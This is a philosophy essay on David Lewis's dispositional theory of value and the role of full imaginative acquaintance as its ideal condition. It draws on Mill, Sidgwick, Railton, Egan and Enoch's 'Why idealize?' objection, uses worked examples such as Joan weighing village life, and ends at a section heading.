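# Imaginative acquaintance as a condition in dispositional theories of value

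## Values as what we would value under ideal conditions

On a dispositional theory of value, being valuable consists in being something that certain subjects would respond to favourably under certain conditions. Such theories belong to metaethics, which studies what value judgements are about and what, if anything, makes them true. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) starts from the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. He refines this to say that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he takes to be conditions of full imaginative acquaintance. A person has this acquaintance when she grasps how things would be if the possible value came about, by imagining it thoroughly and not only hearing facts about it.

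Such theories are attractive partly because they promise to solve a puzzle about motivation, which Michael Smith sets out in the opening paper of Smith, Lewis and Johnston's 1989 symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value*. When people judge that an act is right, they seem to believe something, and they also seem to have some motivation to do the act, at least if they are not exhausted, despairing or otherwise impaired. But motivation requires desire, and on a common view, a belief about how the world is does not guarantee any desire. If rightness is a matter of what one would desire under suitable conditions, the gap between belief and motivation looks narrower, because the belief is already about desire.

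Lewis likewise claims a conceptual link between value and motivation, and he reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. He calls the result subjective, but he holds that we can be wrong about what is valuable. He relies mainly on the words "under ideal conditions" to explain how.

### The comparison with colour

Dispositional theories of value are usually introduced by analogy with colour. On one familiar account, a lemon is yellow because it is disposed to look yellow to people with normal vision in good light. It stays yellow in the dark, since a thing can have a disposition that nothing is triggering, as a glass is fragile even in its box. It also stays yellow under a green bulb, although it looks green there, because its colour depends on how it looks in good light.

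The disposition involves both the thing valued and the person who values it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, a paper on dispositions in general, Lewis imagines a disc that would cause in him a sensation of yellow if he came together with it. This can be described as a disposition of the disc or of Lewis. Similarly, we can say that honesty is disposed to win our favour or that we are disposed to favour honesty. According to *Response-Dependence*, philosophers have suggested much the same treatment for value concepts as for colour concepts, and some go further and conclude that colours and values are projections and not in the world at all. A dispositional theorist need not accept that conclusion, because the disposition is real even if it takes a mind to bring it out.

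The comparison is an introduction and not an argument. Smith thinks Lewis was right not to rest the theory on a tight analogy between values and qualities such as colour. What carries over is the form:

*x* is valuable if and only if subjects *S*, in conditions *C*, would have response *R* to *x*.

For yellow, *R* is an experience of yellow, *S* is people with normal vision, and *C* is something like daylight at a moderate distance. Philosophers who apply the same form to value specify *R*, *S* and *C* very differently.

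The response might be desire, approval, or a more reflective attitude, such as Lewis's choice of desiring to desire the thing. The subjects might be everyone, the person whose good is in question, or "us", as Lewis chose. Specifying the subjects raises a difficulty that has no close parallel in the case of lemons, because normal viewers mostly agree about how lemons look. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) calls it a problem about nonconvergence. If being a value is being disposed to draw a certain response from us, it is unclear what to say if we turn out not to respond alike.

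### Why the conditions cannot stay blank

Suppose a man values lifelong solitude. He is tired of his colleagues and his family, and when he thinks of living alone he pictures a quiet house on a Sunday morning. He values solitude only because he has never thought through what it would be like to be ill with nobody in the next room, to have good news and no one to tell, or to spend an eleventh winter alone. If he did, he would recoil from the idea.

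If the conditions are left unspecified, his present attitude is as good as any other, and solitude is a value (or a value for him) simply because he now values it. He could change his mind later, but he could not discover that he had been mistaken. This is hard to accept, because he would think he had discovered exactly that. A person can also be mistaken by failing to value something that is good for him. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) describes someone who would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and so has no desire for it. Eating it would still benefit him.

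So the theorist needs conditions that screen out responses of the wrong kind, as daylight screens out the green bulb. Information, the obvious candidate, may not be enough for the man in the example. He may know that people who live alone for decades often suffer for it, and even be able to cite the figures, without changing his attitude. He seems to lack a proper sense of what those facts would amount to in a life, rather than any further fact. It does not follow that solitude is bad. Another person might imagine the same life thoroughly, including the eleventh winter, and still value it, and the form of the theory does not imply that she is mistaken.

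The ideal conditions can also be specified in terms of reasoning instead of imagination. Smith does this for rightness, holding that an act is right just in case the agent would desire to do it if he deliberated in accordance with certain principles of reason. His example is a principle of limited altruism, on which it is desirable, other things equal, to relieve someone's pain when one can. This proposal requires the ideal subject to reason well but leaves open whether he also pictures the pain vividly. Smith does not regard his theory of rightness as a competitor to Lewis's theory of value, but the contrast shows that the appeal to imagination is a choice that needs a defence.

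### How imagination came to fill the blank

Sobel traces a line of accounts of a person's good from John Stuart Mill through Henry Sidgwick and Richard Brandt to Peter Railton. The accounts do belong to one lineage, but their wordings differ more than one might expect.

Mill requires judges of value to have actually experienced what they compare, not merely imagined it. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that one pleasure can be more valuable than another in quality as well as amount. The more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. These people are the "only competent judges", and where they disagree the majority decides. The pig and the fool are not competent because they know only their own side of the question. Past experience of both pleasures is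 not sufficient, since the judges must also be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both. Mill needs this requirement because some people start out with high tastes and end in indolence, and so seem to have an informed preference for the lower pleasure. He replies that they had already lost the capacity for the higher pleasure before they gave it up.

Henry Sidgwick makes the move to imagination in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He starts from Hobbes's view that a man's good is whatever he desires, and objects that people desire champagne that is sure to disagree with them, and revenge when they know reconciliation would serve them better. The bad effects, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt". The drinker knows about them, but this knowledge does not affect his desires as it should. So Sidgwick first proposes that the desirable is what one would desire if one had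 a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of getting it.

That account covers a single object considered by itself. For a person's good on the whole, which takes in all the consequences, Sidgwick first considers what someone would choose if he fully imagined the consequences of that one choice. He finds this insufficient because some conduct damages a man's desires so thoroughly that he never regrets it and lives out "the life of a contented pig". Sidgwick's revised account asks what the man would now desire if all the consequences of every line of conduct open to him were "accurately foreseen and adequately realised in imagination". Whether one mind could imagine so many lives at once is a well-known difficulty for later theories of this kind.

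Sidgwick calls this definition intelligible and admissible, and notes that it introduces no judgement of value beyond the facts, actual or hypothetical. But he does not adopt it, because he thinks it closer to common sense to say that a person's good is what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Later writers adopted the definition but mostly dropped Sidgwick's preference for the alternative.

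Roderick Firth's paper "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952) applied a similar idea to moral judgements, but with an ideal observer as the one who responds. On Firth's analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer is omniscient about the non-ethical facts and also "omnipercipient", meaning able to imagine those facts as vividly as if he were perceiving them. Firth evidently thought that omniscience did not guarantee omnipercipience. An observer could know of every injury in a war and still not imagine any of them as vividly as a witness sees them.

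In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly represents the relevant information to himself, at an appropriate time and in an "ideally vivid" way. The repetition matters because Brandt was interested in how the information affects desire, and considering it once may have no effect. He also meant the reflection to be free of value judgements, so that nobody persuades the person to want something.

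Peter Railton (2003) makes the idealised subject a better-placed version of the person himself. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which reprints his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", he gives an actual person A "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers", together with full information about A's constitution, circumstances and history and the laws that govern them. The resulting person, A+, has "complete and vivid knowledge" of himself and his surroundings. A+ reports what he would want A to want if he were to find himself in A's position, rather than what he wants for himself.

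Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus can see that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse and that clear liquids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. The example is convincing support for requiring information but weaker support for requiring imagination, because a doctor could correct Lonnie in one sentence, without Lonnie having to imagine anything vividly. The solitary man is a better example of the need for imagination. Railton's account remains in dispute. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, restates it and argues that it fails to link empirical facts to normative ones.

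### Three jobs for the condition

These writers ask imagination, or experience, to do different work, and it is easy to slide from one kind of work to another.

On the most ambitious reading, what we would value after full imaginative acquaintance makes value claims true. If solitude is valuable, that is because we would value it after imagining it fully, and there is no further fact about its value for us to discover. Sobel makes the point by distinguishing desires that "ground" what is good for a person from desires that merely track it.

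On a more modest view, the response of someone who has imagined the thing is only a test of its value. The thing has that value regardless of the response, but the response is good evidence of it, as a thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever. In explaining Crispin Wright's account of colour, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* similarly distinguishes what determines that a thing has a colour from how a subject knows that it does.

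Imaginative acquaintance can also qualify someone as a judge of value. A person who has never imagined solitude has no standing to judge its value, whatever he would say about it, but he gains some by imagining it. This leaves open whether the judge's verdict creates the value or detects it.

Mill describes the role of experienced people in three ways within a few pages. When he considers what he *means* by a difference of quality between pleasures, he says the only possible answer is that experienced people prefer one to the other, which sounds like an account of what the difference consists in. Later he calls that preference "the test of quality". He also treats the people themselves as judges whom experience has made competent.

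Railton is more explicit. He writes that the underlying facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make it true that clear liquids are in Lonnie's interest, not the fact that Lonnie-Plus would have certain wants. The interest explains the idealised self's wants, "not the other way around". Sobel nevertheless lists Railton among those who endorse full-information accounts, while describing theories on which desires do the grounding. That classification fits Railton's 1986 wording rather badly.

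An objection can rule out full imaginative acquaintance as a test of value judgements without undermining the claim that our dispositions under such acquaintance make those judgements true. Suppose that no human being could ever fully imagine a whole life of solitude. Nobody could then carry out the full test, though partial imagining might still improve a judgement. The truth-making claim could survive, since a disposition can exist even if nothing ever triggers it. That claim would be threatened only if the idea of such imagining were incoherent, or if there were no definite response that the person would have.

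### Meeting, simulating and replacing the condition

A subject meets the condition by being imaginatively acquainted with the thing, so that the subject's own response counts. The solitary man meets it, at least in part, if he thinks the life through.

Someone *simulates* the condition by modeling how an imaginatively acquainted person would respond, without being so acquainted themselves. The man's sister might do this. She has never pictured the life from the inside and has no feelings about it, but she knows him well enough to work out that he would recoil.

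Someone *replaces* the condition if they find out what is valuable from other evidence, without imagining the thing or modelling anyone who does. A researcher who counted how many long-term hermits would choose the life again would be replacing the condition, as would anyone who accepted the majority verdict of Mill's judges on a pleasure they had not tried. Similarly, a blind technician can use a spectrometer to sort yellow samples from blue ones very reliably.

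The boundaries are not always sharp in practice. The sister may find, halfway through her reasoning, that she has started to imagine the house in winter. But simulating and replacing can at most serve as tests. However accurate her prediction, the response she predicts is the one that bears on whether solitude is a value. Her own indifference doesn't settle the question, because a subject's own response counts only if she meets the condition of imaginative acquaintance.

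All of this assumes that there is a definite condition to meet, which is open to doubt. The condition may be impossible to state coherently, because a single subject may not be able to have "full" acquaintance with everything that needs comparing, and "full" and "vivid" may have no meaning that does not already depend on what is valuable. It is also unclear what a mind needs to meet the condition, and in particular whether it must be able to imagine what an experience is like for the one who has it.

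## Lewis's account and the place of imaginative acquaintance in it

Lewis starts with a schematic definition and fills it in by answering five questions: what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the definition holds necessarily or contingently. Imaginative acquaintance is his answer to the question about conditions. It makes little sense without the other answers, because imagining something thoroughly can produce different responses in different people, and Lewis needs to say which of these responses count.

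### Valuing as desiring to desire

Lewis explains valuing in terms of desire rather than belief. If valuing a thing were believing that it is valuable, the definition would be circular, since a value would be whatever we would believe to be a value. The appeal to desire also suits his materialism. *Values and morality* (2005), a chapter on his ethics, points out that materialists have trouble accounting for moral truths, although it adds that everyone else does too. Desires, at least, are among the things that, in Lewis's words, "we need to believe in anyway".

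Desiring something is not enough for valuing it, however, because people often want things they do not value. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, defends a version of Lewis's theory and uses his own smoking as an example. He loves smoking and often wants a Ducados, a Spanish cigarette, but he also wants to be rid of the desire, and he thinks of his will as weak when he lights one. He compares this with an afternoon on which he would like to see a good film but would also like to stay in his office and finish a paper. He can't do both, but he doesn't want to lose either desire and would prefer a world in which he could satisfy both.

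Lewis identifies valuing with desiring to desire. The unwilling smoker desires a cigarette but does not desire to desire one, so he does not value smoking. If he has no desire for an evening without cigarettes but wishes that he did, he values such an evening, although nothing in his behaviour would suggest it.

The difference between desiring something and desiring to desire it matters a good deal when imagination is involved. A smoker who vividly imagines a cigarette will probably want one, and the more thoroughly he imagines it, the more he will want it. If valuing were simply desiring, full imaginative acquaintance would tend to turn cravings into values. On Lewis's account, the smoker values the cigarette only if he wants to want it while fully imagining it, so the craving alone does not count. Imagining the cigarette could still distort this higher-order desire, but it is less obviously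 prone to do so.

Lewis's account still needs some refinement. A man might want to like golf only because his employer plays it, and it would be odd to say that he values golf. Presumably he must have the desire to desire for the thing's own sake. López de Sa considers another amendment, on which valuing is a desire that one desires to have, or perhaps just does not desire to be without. This would exclude someone who wishes she cared about opera but doesn't. It would also imply that a person too depressed to want anything values nothing. Lewis's version seems better here, since such a person may badly want to want things again.

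### What sort of thing can be a value

If valuing is desiring to desire, a value has to be the sort of thing one can desire. Lewis held that every desire can be understood as a desire *de se*, or about oneself. To want something is to want to have a certain property, even if that property is only living in a world with less pain.

Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, draws on two letters that Lewis wrote to Philip Pettit in 1991 to show how this applies to values. Someone *pursues* courage by trying to be courageous, and *promotes* it by trying to make it widespread, which for Lewis amounts to trying to live in a world where it is widespread. Two people who pursue courage have different aims, because each is trying to be brave personally, whereas two people who promote it have the same aim. Someone wondering whether to value being brave herself would have to imagine standing her ground,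 while someone wondering whether to value the spread of courage would have to imagine what living among braver people would be like.

According to Nolan, Lewis treats being a value as close to being good, and moral values are only some of the values he has in mind. Lewis rejected consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on how much good they bring about, so he apparently believed in moral requirements that can conflict with bringing about more good. Nolan finds that the account does not explain why a person whose desires perfectly match what she would desire to desire under ideal conditions would follow such a requirement when it got in the way of something valuable. Nolan's best guess, from the letters, is that Lewis would count keeping one's own hands clean as a further value. That would let the theory account for at least some apparent requirements, but it would also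 make Lewis a kind of consequentialist, though one whose values differ from person to person.

### Fullest possible acquaintance

López de Sa reports that Lewis asks for the fullest acquaintance that the subjects concerned can have with the thing in question.

Joan has lived in city flats all her adult life, and she wonders whether it is valuable to live among neighbours who know her. She has read that such neighbours keep one another's spare keys, notice when somebody's curtains stay closed, and gossip. Like the man who valued solitude, she knows these facts but is largely unmoved by them. The word "neighbour" makes her think of the man downstairs who complained about her bicycle, and her faint dislike of the idea is mostly a dislike of him.

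Joan knows the way of life only by description, so she responds to the description, or to whatever it calls to mind, while Lewis's definition concerns her response to the way of life itself. Lewis argued elsewhere that knowing what an experience is like consists in being able to imagine, remember and recognise it, not in having extra information, so it is not surprising that he requires more than information here.

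Lewis's standard is the *fullest possible* imaginative acquaintance. Imagining comes in degrees, and any lower standard leaves open how the person would have responded if they had imagined more. If Joan imagined only one pleasant evening, imagining a second might change her mind. A higher standard, such as perfect acquaintance, could require more than any human being can do, and it is hard to say how we would respond in a state that none of us could be in. Lewis limits the standard to what is possible for the subjects, so the response is still recognisably theirs. He also makes it relative to the thing imagined, which allows for the fact that we can imagine an evening with neighbours much more completely than thirty years in a monastery.

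Lewis requires only the fullest imaginative acquaintance possible for us, and this limit has a disadvantage. Suppose a group of people can hardly imagine the suffering of animals. The fullest acquaintance possible for them might be very slight, yet it would be ideal by Lewis's standard. He could avoid some such cases by taking "possible for us" to mean possible for human beings generally, so that one group's poor imagination does not lower the standard. This would not help if the whole species were deficient in some respect.

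López de Sa notes that Mark Johnston, in his reply in the 1989 symposium, and Smith, in later work, resisted this part of the theory. Some critics would add awareness of all the relevant non-evaluative facts to the conditions. Lewis leaves it out because he thinks it belongs to the separate task of balancing values against each other. If Joan moved to a village, she would have to commute three hours a day. That is an excellent reason to stay where she is, but it has no bearing on whether being known by one's neighbours is a value. López de Sa tends to agree, although he calls the issue delicate. His own version refers only to "appropriate reflective conditions", to leave room for additions.

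The separation fits Lewis's other views. According to Nolan, he offered no account of how to balance values, and he believed that they conflict "in ways that even God could not pursue some without betraying others". The separation also makes the condition much less demanding than Sidgwick's, since Joan has only one thing to imagine.

But it is not always easy to separate a thing from the facts around it. Suppose the neighbours are friendly only because they hope to buy Joan's garden. She could picture every conversation on the street without knowing this fact. Knowing it would change her response, and it seems relevant to whether this friendliness is a value, not just to how much weight to give it. Lewis can reply that false friendliness is a different thing from friendliness, and that Joan has to imagine the right one. That seems correct, but it means that imaginative acquaintance already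 includes information about whatever makes the thing what it is.

### The canonical method

A dispositional definition suggests a way of finding out whether it applies. To see whether a cloth is really yellow, we take it to the window and look. Lewis's "canonical method" for discovering values is to put oneself in ideal conditions and find out whether one values the thing.

Joan first has to distinguish what she is testing, being known by her neighbours, from other things such as lower rent or country air. She also has to decide whether she means being known herself or living in a society where neighbours generally know each other, since she might value only one of these. In this example, she means being known herself.

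Joan then tries to imagine it. She can easily picture the woman from number 14 handing over a parcel. She goes on to imagine a wet Tuesday in the sixth year, when she wants to get from the car to her door without a conversation, and the week after a hospital appointment, when four people ask about the result though she had told only two of them. She imagines someone knocking because her curtains are closed at noon. She also imagines spending the same years in her flat, because otherwise she might credit the neighbours with comforts she already has.

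Now she looks for her response, and she needs to check more than whether she wants to live like that. She may not want to, because she is shy and the four people make her want to hide. But she may notice that she would like to be a person who welcomed their questions, and that she would be glad to lose the urge to hide. If so, she desires to desire being known, and on Lewis's account she values it. If she is content with her shyness and hopes never to want such company, she does not value it, however kind the neighbours are.

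Finally, Joan has to judge how close she has come to the fullest acquaintance possible. She has certainly not reached it, because she has imagined only a handful of days out of several thousand, and probably chose the ones that make good stories. López de Sa thinks we typically form evaluative judgements this way, by trying to approximate the canonical method without necessarily succeeding. Joan can improve the approximation by staying in a village for a fortnight, reading a novel set in one, or getting her aunt to describe what she did on an ordinary day last winter. These help to the extent that they give her more to imagine with. If she takes her aunt's word that village life is good, she is relying on testimony and no longer approximating the method.

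A partial result is some evidence about the full one, but the strength of the evidence varies. If Joan's response changed with each new scene, she has little idea where it would end up. If the last dozen scenes made no difference, she can be more confident, provided they were not all of the same kind. A favourable result would confirm only that being known by one's neighbours is a value, and she would still have to consider the commute.

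We take the cloth to the window because we already believe that daylight shows colours well, but the corresponding belief about imagination needs defending. David Enoch has objected that if there is no independent fact about value for imagination to reveal, it is unclear why a response after thorough imagining should count for more than any other.

### From value to motivation

Lewis claims that value is connected to motivation through a long series of conditions. Suppose being known by one's neighbours is a value. Joan will value it if she is one of the relevant "we" and is in ideal conditions. She will desire it if her desires also match what she desires to desire. She will then pursue it if no conflicting desires outweigh this one and she is rational enough to do what serves her desires, and she will pursue it effectively if her beliefs about how to do so are roughly true. López de Sa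 quotes Lewis as calling this "a multifariously iffy connection" and insisting that nothing less iffy would be credible.

The connection between *judging* something valuable and being motivated has even more conditions. It holds for someone who reached the judgement by the canonical method and has since either stayed in ideal conditions or kept the desire to desire from those conditions. If someone reached the same judgement in another way, Lewis says, this "would imply nothing about his valuing or desiring or pursuing". Joan might learn from a completely trustworthy source that she would value being known, believe it, and be no more inclined to move than before.

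López de Sa thinks this needs one correction. If the canonical method includes actually reaching ideal conditions, a belief formed by it will be true. But false beliefs about value can motivate people just as well as true ones. He therefore proposes that the connection should hold for anyone who has put herself in what she *takes* to be ideal conditions. This describes motivation better, but it does not make her judgement any more likely to be correct, because she may well think she has imagined everything when she has imagined only sunny weekends.

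This weak connection may lie behind a doubt that Smith expresses in his own symposium paper. He argues that anyone who judges an act desirable and is not motivated to do it is irrational. He is unsure whether a theory of rightness derived from Lewis's theory of value would solve the puzzle about motivation as he understands it. His reservations concern the kind of link with motivation that Lewis secures, and Joan's case shows a possible reason for them. If she accepts the judgement on trust and remains unmoved because she has not done the imagining, Lewis's theory does not imply that she is irrational.

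### If we would respond differently

Suppose Joan's brother Colin imagines the same street as thoroughly as she does and recoils from it. He does not want to become someone who would enjoy being known. No further imagining would change either response. Is being known by one's neighbours a value?

If "we" means everybody, it is not a value, because Colin is not disposed to value it. For almost anything, there may well be someone who is not disposed to value it, so this reading could lead to an error theory, on which people who call things valuable are always mistaken. If "we" means some smaller group, there are values for Joan and values for Colin, but no values as such. Joan could then say "it's a value" and Colin "no, it isn't", and both could be right, so they would only appear to disagree.

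On Nolan's reading of Lewis, the reach of "we" may vary with how widely people actually share the relevant dispositions. In the limiting case, someone who calls a thing valuable speaks only for himself. This makes the theory conditionally relativist. If everyone would respond alike under full acquaintance, "we" can include everyone and the relativity makes no practical difference; otherwise, it covers fewer people. López de Sa restricts "we" from the start to those who are disposed to value exactly as the speaker does on the matter at issue. Joan's remark would be true in the same circumstances on either reading, but on López de Sa's it purports to be about Colin only if he agrees.

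The condition of imaginative acquaintance at least prevents Joan and Colin from reaching this point too quickly. Most disagreements about value are between people who have imagined the thing badly, or have imagined different things under the same name. Colin, for example, may have thought only of the gossip. The theory implies that he and Joan differ deeply about value only if they would still differ after imagining the thing as fully as they can, and nobody knows how often people would.

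Egan tries to avoid both the error theory and splitting value into separate kinds. His proposal uses Lewis's account of belief *de se*, which Jabbari, Javadi and Legenhausen (2022), in *Relativism of Values and De Se Attitudes*, explain with a story about two hunters. A bear comes up behind Ali, and Hossein shouts a warning. Both men believe that there is a bear behind Ali, but Ali runs and Hossein reaches for his gun. On Lewis's account, Ali also ascribes to *himself* the property of having a bear behind him, and Hossein does not. A description of the world that leaves out who one is could not capture what Ali believes.

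Egan holds that value judgements are like Ali's belief. When Joan judges that being known is valuable, she ascribes to herself the property of being disposed to desire to desire it. Colin declines to ascribe that property to himself. Their judgements share a subject matter, because the property is the same for both speakers, yet each may be right. Egan adds Robert Stalnaker's theory of assertion, on which asserting something is roughly proposing that everyone in the conversation accept it. Joan is therefore inviting Colin to ascribe the property to himself too, and his refusal gives them something to disagree about.

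Egan complains that on rival theories, where the content of a value judgement varies with the speaker, two assertions can have the same content although only one of them is evaluative. For instance, "being known is valuable", said by Joan, might have the same content as a psychologist's report about Joan's dispositions. Jabbari and colleagues argue that Egan's own account faces the same complaint, and that any way out of it would be equally open to his rivals. The complaint does seem to apply, since Joan could also report in a detached tone that *she* has the disposition, and she would seem to be ascribing to herself exactly the property that Egan identifies with value. They add that the idea of self-ascription, on which Egan's account depends, is obscure.

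One of the rival theories, set out in *Hybrid Dispositionalism and the Law*, offers an answer of sorts. It combines context-dependent content with value properties that are about *ourselves*, and adds that speakers usually convey an attitude by implicature, suggesting it without stating it. The difference between Joan's judgement and the psychologist's report would then lie in what each suggests. These proposals differ over what Joan and Colin are saying to one another once each has finished imagining, but they all leave the ideal conditions unchanged.

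### Analytic, but not obvious

Lewis offers his definition as analytic, that is, true because of what "value" means. This is hard to accept, partly because our dispositions could have been different, and it does not seem part of the meaning of "value" that cruelty would have been good if we had been nastier. The definition is also far from obvious to people who use the word correctly.

To deal with contingency, a theorist can choose between two versions of the definition, which López de Sa distinguishes roughly as follows:

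Flexible: *x* is good if and only if we are disposed to value *x* under ideal conditions.

On the rigid reading, *x* is good if and only if we, *as we actually are*, are disposed to value *x* under ideal conditions, *as they actually are*.

The flexible and rigid versions agree about everything in the actual world. But if human beings had been disposed, after full imaginative acquaintance, to value humiliating strangers, then doing so would have been good according to the flexible version but not the rigid one, which counts only the dispositions we actually have.

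López de Sa prefers the flexible version. He thinks that *The Simpsons* would no longer be funny if our sense of humour changed completely, and that goodness works in the same way. He also argues that only the flexible version makes the link with motivation necessary. If goodness depends on our actual dispositions, then people with other dispositions could be fully acquainted with something good, have desires in perfect order, and still not want it. Many readers will find this result less troubling than the thought that humiliation could have been good. He acknowledges that his arguments rest on intuitions that opponents may not share.

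He believes that Lewis shares his intuition, but Lewis's summary is more guarded. Lewis writes that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it comes "too close for comfort". The rigid version shows how both claims could be true. It blocks the implication, since we can say truly that humiliation would not have been good. But the people in the imagined case could adopt the same definition, with "as we actually are" referring to them, and say truly that humiliation *is* good. They would have made no mistake about the meaning of the word or about their own psychology.

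Analytic truths need not be obvious. Mathematicians worked with continuous functions for a long time before anyone defined continuity satisfactorily, and the definition was not obvious when it came. Lewis bases his own definition on how we investigate value. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, quotes him as saying that when we investigate value, we ignore the possibility that values differ from what we are disposed to value. He says his theory explains why, since "no such possibility exists". He admits that counterexamples are "not obviously impossible", but thinks this is weak evidence that they are possible. A critic should describe in detail how some particular thing could be a value although we are not disposed to value it, or the reverse, and Lewis has no idea how to do this.

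Svavarsdóttir doubts that we do ignore the possibility. A person can care a great deal about having spotless surroundings and yet doubt that this is of great value. Lewis can reply that such a person may desire cleanliness without desiring to desire it. But this reply does not cover someone who also wants to care about cleanliness, expects to go on wanting this however thoroughly she imagines it, and still wonders whether cleanliness is worth caring about. Svavarsdóttir also suggests that theology can supply the detailed story that Lewis could not think of. A believer might hold, for instance, that God's purposes make certain things valuable even if no human being would ever be disposed to value them. Lewis would presumably think the believer mistaken, but the believer does not seem to be confused about what "value" means.

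Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not shown the theory to be an analysis of our ordinary concept, and that its supporters might do better to recommend it as a reform of the concept. She also considers a "So what?" objection, which asks why someone critically examining her commitments should care what she is disposed to value. If the purpose of asking whether something is valuable were only to learn the answer, an oracle could supply it. Svavarsdóttir suggests that a dispositional theorist should see the purpose as going through the thought and feeling oneself, which an oracle would spoil, much as naming the murderer on the first page spoils a thriller. This gives Joan a reason to do the imagining even if she could learn the result without it, though it fits less well with cases in which she needs the answer by a deadline.

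## Whether imagining a thing reveals its value or helps to constitute it

Joan makes herself imagine the wet Tuesdays as well as the pleasant evenings because her first reaction to village life might be mistaken. She would naturally say that she is trying to get the answer right. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, argues that Lewis cannot explain her efforts that way, because on Lewis's theory our responses under ideal conditions make a thing valuable.

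### The watch

Enoch starts with someone who looks at a watch to find out the time. She has reason to check that the battery has enough charge, since a watch in good order is more likely to show the correct time. But this reason depends on the time being independent of what the watch shows. If the position of the hands determined the time, a fresh battery might change the time, but it could not make the watch more accurate. Whatever the hands showed would be correct because, in the words of a passage Sobel quotes, "that this is the reading would make it right".

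Full imaginative acquaintance has the same role in Lewis's theory as the fresh battery. If village life has its value regardless of how anyone would respond to it, imagining it thoroughly may help us detect that value. But if our response constitutes the value, Lewis needs some other reason for asking us to imagine anything. Without one, the condition looks ad hoc, added only to avoid absurd results. Enoch thinks the same objection applies to idealising theories of well-being, reasons for action and morality.

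Enoch asks why the definition of value should mention imaginative acquaintance at all. One can reply that Lewis identifies value with how we are disposed to respond under certain conditions, and that a hasty response can misrepresent this disposition, so Joan has good reason to imagine more before trusting hers. This is correct, but it takes the definition for granted. If someone defined value as what we would favour after two glasses of wine, then by that definition Joan would have good reason to distrust her sober responses.

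### Fitting the cases

One answer is that the definition needs the condition to classify cases correctly. Without it, lifelong solitude would count as a value for the man who has only pictured a quiet Sunday. Enoch grants, for the sake of argument, that idealised theories get the cases right, and he agrees that theories of actual desire get them badly wrong. But he thinks a theory needs something else in its favour, because in principle we could construct many theories that fit all our judgements.

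Enoch adds that the usual motives for tying value to responses concern people as they actually are. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her and not be "intolerably alienating". Bernard Williams, writing about reasons for action, held that a person's reasons must be able to explain her behaviour. Enoch infers that theorists with these motives ought to start from actual desires, and that they turn to ideal desires only because actual ones give the wrong results.

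This step matters because Enoch says that if the original motives had been neutral between actual and ideal responses, the better fit with cases would be reason enough to idealize. Sobel argues, rightly it seems, that they are neutral or close to it. Someone who would love butter pecan ice cream if she tried it need not feel alienated from it now. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse because any desire he formed from the answer would be alien to him. Enoch's starting point would also give authority to every actual desire, including those that a person wishes she did not have. It would tie an unwilling smoker's good to a craving he wants to be rid of, which is an odd way to avoid alienation.

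He also doubts that theorists have rigged their accounts to guarantee answers they were already sure of. People often complain that nobody could know what a fully informed agent would want, and a philosopher who was rigging an account would be unlikely to choose a procedure whose results are so hard to discover.

### The appeal to practice, and the ideal prophet

Lewis defends his view by appealing to what we do when we are unsure whether something is good. We try to imagine it more fully, and we assume that this improves our judgement. A theory on which value depends on how we would respond if we were fully acquainted with a thing seems to explain this practice.

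Enoch offers a rival explanation. He says our ordinary thinking about value is realist, in that we assume there are facts about value that do not depend on us. We imagine things carefully because we believe, perhaps only implicitly and perhaps falsely, that full imaginative acquaintance is "conducive to the reliable tracking of an independent order of value-facts". Lewis does not share this belief, so he cannot use it to justify requiring full imaginative acquaintance.

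Enoch illustrates the point with what he calls the Ideal Prophet Theory. In it, philosophers who do not believe in God propose that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense it as required. They define both the sensing and the conditions in psychological terms. For example, the prophet must have fasted and be free of worldly ambitions. The theory may fit religious practice very well, since believers listen to prophets and care what state a prophet was in. But believers care because they think a prophet in the right state is better at detecting what God requires. The theorists think there are no such requirements to detect, so although they can describe the believers' method accurately, they cannot use the believers' reason for it.

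In *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2024) questions whether the cases are parallel. He defends a theory of reasons for action with the same form as Lewis's theory of value, on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something just in case she would, if rational, be disposed to do it on the basis of that fact. He argues that taking God out of a religion removes what the practice is about, but that nobody has shown that taking response-independent facts out of our talk about reasons would do the same.

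He supports this with surveys. In work by Jennifer Wright, Piper Grandjean and Cullen McWhite, many participants classed issues such as assisted suicide and stem cell research as moral, but most of those participants thought disagreement about these issues was a matter of personal opinion. They treated some other wrongs as more objective. Enoch gives such opinions little weight because he is interested in what the practice implicitly presupposes rather than what people say about it when asked. Jurjako finds this puzzling, since in the prophet case the participants' beliefs settled what the practice presupposed.

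The surveys are also hard to interpret. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, notes that participants are often told about two people who disagree and asked whether both could be right. A participant who answers yes may mean only that an act is permissible in some situations and wrong in others, which any realist would accept. Jurjako (2026), replying to critics in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, says that this would not hurt his case, because Enoch was the one who claimed that ordinary talk presupposes objectivity. That is a fair point about the burden of proof. But if ordinary talk were neutral about objectivity, it would not support Lewis either, and the survey questions were about moral disagreement, not imagination.

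### What we ignore when we investigate values

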